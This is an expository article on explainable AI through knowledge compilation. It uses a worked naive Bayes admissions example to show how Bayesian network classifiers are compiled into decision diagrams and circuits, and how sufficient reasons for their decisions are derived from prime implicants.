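# Explaining classifiers by compiling them into tractable logical circuits

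## Classifiers as logical functions, and circuits that answer questions quickly

Compiling a classifier into a tractable logical circuit is a method in explainable artificial intelligence, which studies why automated systems reach their decisions. A classifier assigns a case to a class, for example by marking a loan application as approved or declined. The method suits classifiers whose inputs, or features, have a finite number of possible values. It rewrites such a classifier as a circuit of and-gates and or-gates that makes the same decision on every possible input. One can then use the circuit to compute which facts about an applicant were enough to determine the decision, which changes would have reversed it, and whether it depended on a protected feature such as gender. Much of the theory comes from Adnan Darwiche and his co-authors at the University of California, Los Angeles. It builds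 on knowledge compilation, an older branch of AI research that rewrites a logical formula once, with some initial computation, so that many later questions about it can be answered quickly.

A classifier with finitely many possible inputs computes a finite function, however complicated its arithmetic. An instance is one complete input, with a value for every feature. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call the map from instances to decisions the decision function. A Bayesian network, a neural network and a lookup table can all compute the same decision function, and so can classifiers with quite different parameters. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a single artificial neuron with three yes/no inputs A, B and C, which outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B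 − 1.05C is at least 0.52. A neuron that outputs 1 when A + B − C is at least 1 agrees with it on all eight instances. Both compute the rule "A or B if C is absent, A and B if C is present", so anyone who wants to know how the neuron behaves can study the rule instead of the weights.

The widely used explanation tools LIME, SHAP and Anchors treat the classifier as a black box and work from samples of its behaviour. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on inputs near the one being explained, SHAP estimates how much each feature contributed to the output, and Anchors searches for a set of feature values that keeps the decision the same with high probability. A formula equivalent to the decision function covers every instance, so conclusions drawn from it have no sampling error, but obtaining the formula can take a lot of computation.

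The method requires discrete features, but it can also handle some classifiers with continuous ones. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, discusses a decision tree that compares a patient's age only with 18 and 40, and body mass index only with 25, 27 and 30. Patients who fall in the same intervals always get the same decision, so the tree needs to distinguish only three times four, or twelve, instances. A classifier that computes a weighted sum of raw numbers has no such cut points, so its designer has to divide the features into ranges before the method applies.

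### An admissions classifier

In the running example, from Shih and colleagues, a university decides whether to admit a student based on four yes/no features: prior work experience (W), first-time applicant status (F), a pass in the entrance exam (E), and a grade point average that meets the university's expectation (G).

The classifier is a Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose edges carry conditional probabilities. One variable is the class and the others are features. The decision is positive when the probability of the positive class, given the features, reaches a threshold. This classifier has the simplest structure, naive Bayes, in which the only edges run from the class to each feature, so the features are independent of one another once the class is fixed. Each feature therefore needs only two numbers. The false positive rate is the probability that the feature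 is positive for an applicant in the negative class, and the false negative rate is the probability that it is negative for an applicant in the positive class.

| Feature | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| W, work experience | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| F, first-time applicant | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| E, entrance exam | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| G, grade point average | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The prior probability of the positive class is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.50.

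Take an applicant with work experience who applies for the first time, passes the exam and has a poor grade average: W, F and E positive, G negative. For the positive class, multiply the prior by the probability of each observed value:

0.30 × 0.96 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.0024192

For the negative class:

0.70 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.89 = 0.0018690

The probability of the positive class is the first number divided by the sum of the two, 0.0024192 / 0.0042882 = 0.5642. It exceeds 0.50, so the university admits the applicant. Repeating the calculation for the other fifteen instances gives the complete decision function.

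| W | F | E | G | Probability of positive class | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | 0.0002 | reject |
| − | − | − | + | 0.0426 | reject |
| − | − | + | − | 0.0006 | reject |
| − | − | + | + | 0.1438 | reject |
| − | + | − | − | 0.0016 | reject |
| − | + | − | + | 0.2933 | reject |
| − | + | + | − | 0.0060 | reject |
| − | + | + | + | 0.6105 | admit |
| + | − | − | − | 0.0354 | reject |
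| + | − | − | + | 0.9057 | admit |
| + | − | + | − | 0.1218 | reject |
| + | − | + | + | 0.9732 | admit |
| + | + | − | − | 0.2552 | reject |
| + | + | − | + | 0.9890 | admit |
| + | + | + | − | 0.5642 | admit |
| + | + | + | + | 0.9971 | admit |

No probability falls between 0.2933 and 0.5642, so any threshold in that gap would give the same sixteen decisions. Any prior from 0.25 to 0.50 would also leave the last column unchanged. Darwiche reports a similar result for a naive Bayes classifier for pregnancy tests, where the prior of 0.87 could be anywhere from 0.684 to 0.970 without changing a decision.

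Six instances end in admission. Four of them are the instances with both W and G positive. In the other two, one of W and G is positive and the applicant has both F and E. Writing ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the classifier admits exactly the instances that satisfy

Δ = (W ∧ G) ∨ (W ∧ F ∧ E) ∨ (F ∧ E ∧ G).

The rates explain the shape of this formula. A good grade average multiplies the odds of the positive class by 0.97/0.11, about 8.8, and work experience by 9.6, while a passed exam multiplies them by only 0.40/0.15, about 2.7. An applicant with both W and G is therefore admitted whatever the other features are, while an applicant with only one of them needs all the other features to be positive. Every feature counts in favour of admission when it is positive, so no negated variable appears in Δ. Shih and colleagues call such classifiers monotone, meaning that turning a feature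 from negative to positive can never turn an admission into a rejection.

Δ is the class formula for admission, and its negation ¬Δ is the class formula for rejection. A classifier with more than two classes has one such formula per class, and every instance satisfies exactly one of them.

### Terms, clauses and their prime forms

A literal is a variable or its negation, such as G or ¬G. A term joins literals of different variables with "and", as in W ∧ G, while a clause joins them with "or", as in W ∨ E.

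An implicant of a formula is a term that guarantees the formula is true, whatever values the remaining variables take. W ∧ F ∧ G is an implicant of Δ, since every applicant with those three properties is admitted. But F is unnecessary, because W ∧ G already guarantees admission. A prime implicant is an implicant that loses its guarantee if any literal is dropped. W ∧ G is prime because the table has rejected applicants with W alone and with G alone. The prime implicants of Δ are W ∧ G, W ∧ F ∧ E and F ∧ E ∧ G, the three terms of the formula as written above.

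Conversely, an implicate of a formula is a clause that holds whenever the formula does. Everyone this classifier admits has work experience or has passed the exam, so W ∨ E is an implicate of Δ. An implicate is prime if removing any literal from it leaves a clause that is no longer an implicate. W ∨ F ∨ E is also an implicate of Δ, but it is not prime because F can be removed. Δ has five prime implicates: W ∨ F, W ∨ E, W ∨ G, F ∨ G and E ∨ G. Their conjunction is equivalent to Δ. Negating each of them gives the prime implicants of ¬Δ, which are the minimal combinations of failings that guarantee rejection. For example, ¬E ∧ ¬G is a prime implicant of ¬Δ, so the classifier rejects any applicant who satisfies it, with or without work experience.

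Later sections explain single decisions by deriving sufficient reasons from prime implicants and necessary reasons from prime implicates. Listing them all is easy with four features, but a formula can have exponentially many prime implicants, and each new feature doubles the length of the truth table. Larger classifiers therefore need a more compact representation to compute with.

### Circuits and the satisfiability question

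A circuit in negation normal form (NNF) consists of and-gates and or-gates, with negation applied only to variables. Its inputs are therefore literals (variables or their negations) and the constants true and false. The size of a circuit is its number of wires. One gate can feed several others, so a circuit can include a shared part once where a formula would repeat it. As an NNF circuit, Δ has an or-gate at the top, fed by three and-gates with two, three and three literals as inputs.

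*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis 2011, first published in 2002) compares more than a dozen restricted forms of NNF circuit by size and by which questions can be answered on each in polynomial time. It distinguishes languages in which people write formulas from languages into which a program compiles them. People need not be able to read the second kind. The circuits below are of that kind, since they are used to compute explanations and applicants are not expected to read them.

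The most basic question about a formula is whether it is satisfiable, meaning that some instance makes it true. This question is NP-complete for arbitrary formulas and for arbitrary NNF circuits, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. It becomes tractable when the circuit is AND-decomposable, meaning that the inputs of each and-gate share no variables. The circuit for Δ is AND-decomposable because each of its and-gates combines literals of different variables.

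Satisfiability can then be checked in linear time by marking every gate, from the inputs upward, as satisfiable or not. A literal is satisfiable, and the constant false is not. An or-gate is satisfiable exactly when at least one of its inputs is. An and-gate is satisfiable exactly when all its inputs are. If one input can never be true, neither can the gate. If each input can be made true, the settings that do so can be combined to make the gate true, because no two inputs share a variable. The circuit is satisfiable exactly when its top gate is, and the procedure uses each wire once.

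Without decomposability the and-gate step fails. X and ¬X are each satisfiable, and X ∧ ¬X is not.

The linear-time satisfiability test can also answer other questions through conditioning. Conditioning a circuit on a term replaces each literal that the term settles with the constant true or false. For example, to find out whether the university could ever admit someone with neither work experience nor a pass in the exam, we condition Δ on ¬W ∧ ¬E. Each of the three and-gates then has a false input, so the circuit is unsatisfiable and the answer is no. This also proves that W ∨ E is an implicate of Δ, and the same test works for any clause. Of the restrictions that Darwiche and Marquis imposed singly on NNF circuits, only decomposability made any of their questions easy.

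The corresponding property for or-gates is OR-decomposability, which a circuit has when the inputs of each or-gate share no variables. Joining the five prime implicates of Δ with one and-gate gives an OR-decomposable circuit, but not an AND-decomposable one, because W occurs in three of the five. The proof above, with the roles of the gates exchanged, shows that one can test in linear time whether an OR-decomposable circuit is always true.

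### Determinism and counting

The classifier admits six of the instances in the table. Adding up the instances that satisfy each term of the three-gate circuit for Δ gives eight, with four for W ∧ G, two for W ∧ F ∧ E and two for F ∧ E ∧ G. This total is too high because the applicant who is positive on everything satisfies all three terms and is counted three times.

A circuit is deterministic when no instance makes two inputs of the same or-gate true. The following circuit for Δ is both deterministic and decomposable:

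Δ = (W ∧ (G ∨ (¬G ∧ F ∧ E))) ∨ (¬W ∧ G ∧ F ∧ E).

Circuits with both properties are called d-DNNF circuits. Assigning 1 to every literal, multiplying at and-gates and adding at or-gates gives the number of satisfying instances. Multiplication is right because the inputs of an and-gate share no variables, so every way of satisfying one can be combined with every way of satisfying the others. Addition is right because no instance satisfies more than one input of an or-gate.

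The count still needs one correction. In the part G ∨ (¬G ∧ F ∧ E), the first input leaves F and E free, so it represents four combinations of their values, while the second represents one. Conjoining G with (F ∨ ¬F) and (E ∨ ¬E), which each contribute a factor of 2, corrects the count to 4 + 1 = 5 admissions with work experience and 1 without, or 6 in all. A circuit is smooth when the inputs of each or-gate mention the same variables, and Darwiche (2022) notes in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* that any circuit can be made smooth in quadratic time.

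The same pass works with probabilities on the literals instead of 1s. With the positive-class rates from the first table it gives 0.950, so the classifier admits 95 per cent of applicants in the positive class. With the negative-class rates it gives 0.017, or 1.7 per cent of applicants in that class. Both figures are computed exactly, with one pass for each through a circuit of about a dozen gates.

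Counting can also be used to test whether a term is an implicant. After the circuit is conditioned on W ∧ G, all four combinations of F and E satisfy it, so the term guarantees admission. Darwiche and Marquis show that if a circuit is only decomposable, neither counting nor the implicant test has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

*A Circus of Circuits* (Amarilli, Arenas and colleagues, 2024) points out that determinism is hard to verify. We can check decomposability by comparing the variables below the inputs of each and-gate, but determinism depends on the functions that the inputs of each or-gate compute. The forms below guarantee determinism by construction.

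### Decision diagrams

An ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD, is a graph in which each node tests one feature and has two outgoing edges, one for each value. Every path tests the features in the same order and ends at yes or no.

A diagram for the admissions classifier can test W, then G, then F, then E. If W and G are both positive, the path ends at yes, and if both are negative, it ends at no. If exactly one is positive, the path leads to the same F node in either case. A negative F ends at no, and a positive F leads to the E node, where the exam result decides the answer. This diagram has five test nodes. The smallest diagram with the order W, F, E, G has six, and the order can affect size far more for larger functions.

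An OBDD is a circuit in a different notation, in which each node that tests X, with μ as its positive branch and ν as its negative branch, stands for the gates (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν). The or-gate is deterministic because X and ¬X exclude each other, and the and-gates are decomposable because no path tests X twice. Satisfiability and counting therefore take linear time. Negation is even easier, since swapping the yes and no endings turns a diagram for admission into one for rejection. The fixed order also allows a polynomial-time test of whether two diagrams, and hence two classifiers, agree on every instance.

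A Decision-DNNF keeps the or-gates of that form, each of which branches on the value of one variable, but drops the fixed order. It is AND-decomposable, and between the or-gates it may contain and-gates that split a problem into independent parts. In the example, one and-gate with inputs F and E replaces the F node and the E node, and the W and G branches stay the same. Satisfiability and counting still take linear time. But swapping the constants true and false no longer negates the circuit, because the negation of F ∧ E is ¬F ∨ ¬E, which is not an and-gate. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) computes explanations from Decision-DNNFs, so it starts with a circuit for ¬Δ when the decision to explain is a rejection.

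### Sentential decision diagrams

A sentential decision diagram, or SDD, branches on whole formulas where an OBDD branches on a single variable. It follows a vtree, a binary tree with the variables at its leaves, which fixes how the circuit may split them. Take a vtree whose left half holds W and G and whose right half holds F and E. The SDD for Δ then has at its top an or-gate over three and-gates, each of which pairs a formula about W and G with a formula about F and E:

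- W ∧ G, paired with true
- exactly one of W and G, paired with F ∧ E
- ¬W ∧ ¬G, paired with false

The left-hand formulas are called primes and the right-hand ones are called subs. Both are SDDs over the halves of the vtree. By definition, each instance makes exactly one prime true.

Each instance therefore makes exactly one prime true, and the circuit takes the value of the matching sub. This makes the or-gate deterministic, and the vtree makes the and-gates decomposable, so satisfiability can be checked in linear time, as can counting after smoothing. Replacing each sub with its negation, here false, ¬(F ∧ E) and true, reverses the output on every instance and so negates the circuit. Shi and colleagues report that this takes linear time. An OBDD is the special case in which the left branch of every split in the vtree holds a single variable X, so the primes are just X and ¬X.

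Each added condition leaves fewer circuits to choose from, so the smallest one left may be much larger. The extreme case is a plain list of admitted instances, which makes every question easy to answer but can double in length with each new feature. Darwiche's 2022 survey reports that some functions have small SDDs but only exponentially large OBDDs, and that some have small Decision-DNNFs but only exponentially large OBDDs. It also reports that neither SDDs nor Decision-DNNFs are always more compact, since each form represents some functions compactly that the other does not.

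## Compiling Bayesian network classifiers into circuits

The admissions circuits above come from a truth table with sixteen rows. A classifier with thirty yes/no features has more than a billion instances, so a compiler has to find the circuit without listing them all. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) gives an algorithm that does this for naive Bayes classifiers. It looks at one feature at a time and merges partial inputs as soon as they lead to the same decision for each setting of the remaining features.

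### Naive Bayes: expand, then merge

The odds of the positive class are its probability divided by the probability of the negative class. In a naive Bayes classifier, each observed feature multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so it adds a fixed weight to the log-odds. The admissions classifier has prior log-odds of ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85, and its threshold of 0.50 corresponds to log-odds of 0. Work experience adds ln(0.96/0.10) = 2.26, and a lack of it adds ln(0.04/0.90) = −3.11. The other weights follow from the rates in the same way.

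| Feature | Weight if positive | Weight if negative |
|---|---|---|
| W, work experience | 2.26 | −3.11 |
| F, first-time applicant | 1.25 | −0.98 |
| E, entrance exam | 0.98 | −0.35 |
| G, grade point average | 2.18 | −3.39 |

The compiler tests the features in a fixed order, here W, F, E, G, and keeps a running total. After W, F and E, only the grade average is left, which will add either 2.18 or −3.39. An applicant whose total is then at least 3.39 gets in with any grade average, and one whose total is below −2.18 cannot get in. For totals in between, the decision depends on the grade average.

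| W | F | E | Running total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 3.65 | admit |
| + | + | − | 2.32 | depends on G |
| + | − | + | 1.41 | depends on G |
| + | − | − | 0.09 | depends on G |
| − | + | + | −1.73 | depends on G |
| − | + | − | −3.06 | reject |
| − | − | + | −3.96 | reject |
| − | − | − | −5.29 | reject |

Four of the eight partial inputs depend on G. Their totals range from −1.73 to 2.32, but in all four cases the classifier admits the applicant if and only if G is positive, so the compiler gives them a single G node. An applicant with work experience who has applied before reaches that node with either exam result, so this branch needs no E node. The finished OBDD has 6 decision nodes (one for W, two for F, two for E and one for G), compared with 15 in the full decision tree.

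The compiler can find such merges without trying every completion. *Explaining Classifiers* (Shih, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes the technique. With each finished node, the compiler stores the interval of running totals for which that node is correct, computed from the intervals of the node's branches. For the E node reached by applicants who are positive on both W and F, a pass adds 0.98 and must bring the total to at least 3.39, where admission is certain. A fail subtracts 0.35 and must leave the total between −2.18 and 3.39, where G decides. Both conditions hold for totals from 2.41 up to 3.74, so any other combination of W and F with a total in that range could reuse the node. When the compiler reaches a new branch, it checks for a suitable existing node with a binary search through the stored intervals.

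At the root, the interval runs from −1.11 to 0.03. These are the log-odds of priors between 0.249 and 0.508, which is why the priors in the range given earlier are interchangeable. Chan and Darwiche also compute how far a probability table can change without altering any decision. With their diagrams, one can efficiently test whether two naive Bayes classifiers are equivalent and, if not, describe where they differ.

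### How large the diagram can become

Merging also limits the diagram's worst-case size. After k of n yes/no features, there are at most 2^k partial inputs. The remaining n − k features can add at most 2^(n−k) different amounts, which divide the possible totals into at most 2^(n−k) + 1 intervals, each needing one node. The number of partial inputs limits the size of levels near the top of the diagram, and the number of intervals limits those near the bottom. The widest level is halfway down, and all levels together have O(2^(n/2)) nodes. For features with up to b values, the bound is O(b^(n/2)) nodes and O(n·b^(n/2)) time. With thirty yes/no features, 2^(n/2) is 32,768.

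Shih and colleagues compiled a naive Bayes classifier that predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from their votes on 16 issues. The resulting OBDD has 630 nodes and covers 65,536 instances. The limits for each level add up to a maximum of 772 nodes for 16 features, so this classifier is close to the worst case.

A much better general bound is impossible for OBDDs. A naive Bayes classifier with yes/no features compares a weighted sum with a threshold, and Chubarian and Turán's *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers* cites a 1997 result that some functions of this form need OBDDs whose size grows faster than any polynomial in n.

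Shih and colleagues also prove that compiling a naive Bayes classifier into an OBDD is NP-hard. The proof starts from number partitioning, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of positive integers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. Given integers a₁ to aₙ, they construct a naive Bayes classifier with a prior of one half, in which feature i adds aᵢ to a total when it is positive and subtracts aᵢ when it is negative. The total for an instance is the sum of one group minus the sum of the other, so it is zero exactly when the two groups have equal sums.

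Flipping every feature of an instance reverses the sign of its total. Exactly half of the instances therefore have a positive total if no division balances, and fewer than half do if some division balances, because a balanced division gives a total of zero. For the integers 1, 2 and 4, four of the eight totals are positive. For 1, 2 and 3, where 1 + 2 = 3, only three are. A program can count the instances with a positive total in linear time on an OBDD, so a polynomial-time compiler would solve number partitioning in polynomial time. The proof relies only on fast counting, so it also applies to SDDs and every other form on which counting takes polynomial time.

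### Networks with hidden variables

Bayesian networks more general than naive Bayes can have hidden variables between the class and the features, in which case a running total of log-odds no longer summarises the features processed so far. Suppose a hidden variable for academic ability influences both the exam result and the grade average. Passing the exam then changes the probability of a good grade average even when the class is fixed, so two partial inputs with equal log-odds can lead to different decisions even if their remaining features are the same.

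Shih and colleagues extended the method to latent-tree classifiers, which are tree-shaped networks with the class at the root, the features at the leaves and hidden variables in between. Once the compiler has processed every feature below one child of the root, those features affect the remaining decision only through the prior of the class. The compiler therefore processes one subtree at a time, always taking the child with the fewest features next, and merges after each one. When only one child is left, it moves down to that child and continues.

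The bound for latent trees is larger than for naive Bayes because branches are not guaranteed to merge inside a subtree. After i features, the diagram has on the order of min(b^i, b^(n−i)) open branches. The compiler picks the smallest of at least two remaining subtrees, so the next one contains at most half of the remaining n − i features. Expanding it can multiply the number of branches by b^((n−i)/2). The product peaks at b^(3n/4) when i is n/2, which is about 5.9 million branches for thirty yes/no features. If the features are spread evenly over the children of the root, the bound drops back to O(b^(n/2)).

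*Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) removed the restriction to trees. Its algorithm looks for a variable H that splits the features into two sets U and V, such that V is independent of both U and the class given H. The values u of the features in U then affect the rest of the problem only through two small tables, the probability of the class given u and the probability of H given the class and u. The compiler can use these tables to replace the original network with a smaller one that consists of the class, H and the part of the network below H. Shih proves in his thesis that, for all values v of the features in V, the smaller classifier makes the same decision on v as the original makes on u and v.

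When H has only two values, one number again determines whether two partial inputs are equivalent. Write c for the positive class and t for the threshold, and let a₀ = P(c, H=0 | u) − t·P(H=0 | u), with a₁ defined in the same way for H=1. The decision on v is positive exactly when

a₀·P(v | H=0) + a₁·P(v | H=1) ≥ 0.

If a₀ and a₁ are both positive or both negative, the decision no longer depends on v. If a₁ is positive and a₀ is negative, the decision is positive when the ratio of P(v | H=0) to P(v | H=1) is at most a₁/(−a₀). This threshold serves the same purpose as the running total in naive Bayes. The compiler can merge partial inputs if their thresholds fall into the same interval and they have matching signs for a₀ and for a₁.

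A block ordering applies this split repeatedly by dividing the features into successive blocks, with a two-valued split variable at every boundary. The algorithm builds an ordinary decision tree inside each block and merges nodes at the boundary, so the size of the OBDD depends heavily on the largest block. Each block has a sum, which is the number of features in the block plus either the number before it or the number from the block onward, whichever is smaller. The largest of these sums is the width w, and the OBDD has O(2^w) nodes. A ladder-shaped network with blocks of two or three features has a width of about n/2, which almost matches the guarantee for naive Bayes. A network without usable split variables forms a single block, and the algorithm then has to go through every instance.

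Shih's measurements show how much the size of the largest block affects compilation time. For classifiers on subsets of the features of emdec6g, a 168-node network, compilation took 11 seconds with 27 features and a largest block of 10, but 2,487 seconds with 30 features and a largest block of 21. His largest example, with 38 features from the network tcc4e, took 91,332 seconds (just over 25 hours) and produced a diagram with 22,508 nodes. The threshold also has a strong effect, since one that puts nearly all instances in one class often gives a tiny diagram quickly, while a balanced one usually gives a larger diagram.

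### Approximate diagrams of polynomial size

Chubarian and Turán accept a small error to get a diagram of polynomial size. They study tree-augmented naive Bayes classifiers, in which each feature can depend on one other feature as well as on the class. The log-odds are then a sum of weights for single features and for linked pairs of features, and the links form a forest.

An exact diagram for such a classifier has to record the running total and the values of tested features that are linked to untested ones. In a forest of n features, the features can always be ordered so that the diagram records at most 2·log₃ n of these values at a time, which have at most about n^1.3 combinations. The running totals can make the diagram much larger, since there can be exponentially many of them.

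The approximation reduces the number of totals at each level of the diagram, starting from the last. For each total at a level, the algorithm computes the probability that a random input with that total is accepted. This probability never falls as the total rises. The algorithm keeps a polynomial number of totals, spaced so that skipping the ones in between changes the probability by a factor of at most 1 + δ, for a small δ proportional to ε/n. It redirects each edge that led to a discarded total to the next larger total it kept. The resulting diagram has a size polynomial in the number of features, the number of bits in the probabilities and 1/ε, and it errs with probability at most ε. Because totals are only rounded up, the diagram errs only by accepting instances that the exact classifier rejects.

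The probability of error is measured on inputs drawn from the network's own distribution, which may differ from that of real applicants. A more serious problem for explanations is that a statement that certain facts guarantee a decision covers every completion of those facts, including the improbable ones. Suppose a diagram differs from the admissions classifier on a single instance, the applicant who has work experience and passed the exam but is negative on F and G. The network gives this instance a probability of 0.9 per cent, so the diagram is right 99.1 per cent of the time. But W ∧ E guarantees admission only in the diagram, because the classifier rejects that applicant. Chubarian and Turán prove their result without experiments, so it is also unclear how large the approximate diagrams are for real networks.

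### Feature trees and early classification

Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, return to exact compilation for networks of any structure. Their algorithm checks at many points whether the features seen so far determine the class and, if so, skips the remaining features. It does not search for equivalent partial inputs.

The algorithm uses a jointree, a standard structure for probability calculations in Bayesian networks. Each node of a jointree holds a set of network variables called its cluster. Every variable appears together with its parents in at least one cluster, and a variable that appears in two clusters also appears in every cluster on the path between them. The variables shared by two neighbouring clusters form the separator of the edge between them. Given the values of the separator variables, the variables found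 only on one side of the edge are independent of those found only on the other side. The width of a jointree is the size of its largest cluster minus one, and the time needed for probability calculations grows exponentially with the width.

A feature tree is a connected part of the jointree in which the class and all the features appear. An edge of the feature tree is useful for splitting features when its separator contains neither the class nor any feature. Let U be the features on the same side as the class and V those on the other side. If u and v are values for these two sets, s ranges over the values of the separator and y is a class, then

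P(y, u, v) = Σₛ P(y, u, s) · P(v | s).

Separators can contain several variables, which gives the algorithm more places to split than a block ordering does. Zhang and Darwiche give the example of a network with a class A, hidden variables B and C, and features D, E and F. Its only block ordering puts E and F in one block and D in the next, with B as the split variable. The jointree has an edge with the separator {B, C} that divides D from E and F, so the new algorithm can check after D whether E and F still matter.

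To check a class i, the algorithm compares it with each rival class j by computing the difference P(yᵢ, u, s) − P(yⱼ, u, s) for every value s of the separator. For any values v of the remaining features, the final comparison between the two classes is a sum of these differences with the non-negative weights P(v | s). If all the differences are zero or negative for some rival, no completion of u can belong to class i. If they are all positive for every rival, every completion belongs to class i. Otherwise the algorithm must look at more features. With two classes, a threshold of one half and a separator of one two-valued variable, the check settles the class in the situation described above, where a₀ and a₁ have the same sign.

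Suppose the exam result and the grade average depend on the class only through a hidden variable for ability, which is high or low. For one applicant, work experience and first-time status might give joint probabilities of 0.10 for admission and 0.04 for rejection with high ability, and 0.06 and 0.05 with low ability. The differences, 0.06 and 0.01, are both positive, so the algorithm can admit the applicant without considering the exam or the grade average.

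If the difference for low ability were −0.01, the check would be inconclusive. A combination of exam result and grade average with probability 0.1 under high ability and 0.9 under low ability would give 0.1 × 0.06 − 0.9 × 0.01 = −0.003, which means rejection. The check can also be inconclusive when the outcome is certain. If no combination of results were more than five times as probable under low ability as under high ability, the sum would always be positive, but the algorithm would still examine the remaining features. This makes the algorithm slower but never makes the circuit wrong.

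The check never applies to a naive Bayes classifier, because every separator contains the class and so the feature tree has no edge of the required kind. The algorithm would examine all sixteen instances of the admissions example. Chan and Darwiche's method remains the better choice for such networks.

### Building the circuit

To obtain the formula for class i, the algorithm first builds an AND-decomposable circuit for all instances outside the class. It starts at a node of the feature tree that contains the class and works outward. At an inner node with two children, it performs the check for each combination of values of the features below the left child. If the outcome is still open, it recursively compiles the features below the right child. It joins the left-hand values and the right-hand circuit with an and-gate and collects the results under an or-gate. The and-gates are decomposable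 because no feature appears below both children. At a leaf, the algorithm computes the most probable class for each remaining combination and keeps the combinations that fall outside class i. It computes the probabilities for the left-hand features once and reuses them in every later call.

Negating this circuit swaps and-gates with or-gates and replaces each literal with its opposite. The result is an OR-decomposable circuit of the same size for class i, and this form allows explanations to be computed in linear time. The OBDDs produced by the older compilers can also be converted to this form, because the gates for a node, (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν), are equivalent to (¬X ∨ μ) ∧ (X ∨ ν), in which neither or-gate has X on both sides.

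The new method does handle more than two classes, unlike the block-ordering algorithm, which assumes two because it reduces each partial input to one number and a threshold. Zhang and Darwiche's algorithm compiles one formula per class and allows features with any finite number of values. They demonstrate it on a small disease classifier with three disease types and 18 instances. With slight changes, the algorithm also produces an OR-decomposable circuit for "any class except i", which one needs to explain why a patient did not receive a particular diagnosis.

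### The width bound

The new algorithm runs in O(n·exp(w)) time, where n is the number of variables in the network and w is the width of the compilation. This width is the largest of three quantities. The first is the width of the jointree. The second is calculated for the path that follows right-hand children from the root, by adding the number of features outside a node's subtree to the size of the node's cluster. The third is calculated for the subtrees that branch off to the left of that path, by adding the number of features in a subtree to the subtree's own width. Computing a probability separately for every instance would take O(n·exp(x + j)) time, where x is the number of features and j is the width of the jointree. Zhang and Darwiche computed both exponents for three networks, averaging w over all the targets in their benchmark.

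| Network | Features | Jointree width | Compilation width | Width of enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| win95pts | 16 | 9 | 17.1 | 25 |
| cpcs54 | 13 | 14 | 18.1 | 27 |
| andes | 22 | 18 | 27.7 | 40 |

For andes the exponent is 12.3 lower, which with two-valued variables corresponds to a factor of about 5,000. But w is still larger than the number of features in all three networks, and it can never be smaller, because the last node on the right-hand path has its own features in its cluster and all the others outside it, so the quantity for that node is at least x. The guarantee thus comes from sharing probability calculations between instances, and it covers the case where the algorithm has to visit every instance. The bound on the size of the circuit, O(x·exp(x)) nodes, is also exponential in the number of features. Any larger saving depends on how often the check settles a partial input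 early, which varies between classifiers.

### Results on 554 problems

Zhang and Darwiche compared their program with the published program for the 2019 algorithm on 554 problems from five networks, including win95pts, which diagnoses printer faults, and andes, which assesses students. Each problem consists of a network, a set of features, a target variable with two values and a threshold. They tested each combination of network, features and target at a threshold of 0.5 and at the average probability of the class over all instances, which usually divides the instances more evenly. Each program had four hours per problem on the same type of processor. The 2019 program solved 166 problems and the new one solved 492, or 89 per cent.

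The 2019 program is written in Java and the new one in Python. Python usually runs more slowly than Java, so the choice of language probably made the measured gap smaller. The gap still depends on the implementations as well as the algorithms, and on the problems chosen. The benchmark uses each of the 86 root variables of andes as a target, with two feature sets and two thresholds, so 344 of the 554 problems come from that one network. All targets have two values because the older program cannot handle more, so the 18-instance disease classifier is the only evidence of how the new algorithm behaves with more than two classes.

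Zhang and Darwiche also compare running times and circuit sizes with those published for the 2019 algorithm, for four targets in the andes network with all 22 features and a threshold of 0.5.

| Target | Seconds, 2019 | Seconds, 2026 | Times faster | Nodes, 2019 | Nodes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 11,708 | 12 | 976 | 47 | 5 |
| CNBG | 24,374 | 30 | 812 | 2,893 | 2,453 |
| MDA | 26,614 | 1,936 | 14 | 5,454 | 2,894 |
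| VKE | 27,495 | 262 | 105 | 2,107 | 1,725 |

For the target CNBG, the circuit with 2,453 nodes represents 1,719,892 positive instances out of 4,194,304. The older times and sizes are identical to those in Shih's thesis, so they apparently come from the original runs in 2019, and newer hardware may explain part of the difference in times. It could hardly explain the factor of 800 for CNBG, but it could explain a noticeable part of the factor of 14 for MDA. The node counts are only roughly comparable, since one test node of an OBDD corresponds to three gates in a circuit.

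MDA took 160 times as long as TK with the same network, features and threshold. The check evidently settles far fewer partial inputs early for some targets than for others, and the width bound does not predict this. The new program failed to finish 62 of the 554 problems within four hours, and no problem in the benchmark has more than 30 features. For tcc4e and emdec6g, which have 60 and 117 leaf variables, Zhang and Darwiche used between 27 and 30 of the leaves as features. A classifier on all 117 leaves of emdec6g would have 2^117 instances, and none of the algorithms above is guaranteed to compile it in less than exponential time.

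## Sufficient reasons: minimal sets of facts that fix a decision

In the admissions classifier, work experience (W) and a good grade average (G) together guarantee admission, and neither does so alone. The set {W, G} is therefore a sufficient reason for admitting an applicant who has both.

Shih and colleagues give an exact definition. A set z of feature values is a sufficient reason for the decision on an instance x if

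- every value in z is also a value of x,
- the classifier makes the same decision on every instance that contains z, and
- no proper subset of z has both of these properties.

A sufficient reason z for the decision on x is a prime implicant that x satisfies, taken from Δ if x is admitted and from ¬Δ if x is rejected. F ∧ E ∧ G is a prime implicant of Δ, but it cannot explain the admission of someone who failed the exam. Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, because the complete instance fixes the decision, and deleting values one at a time while the remaining values still fix it always ends in a sufficient reason.

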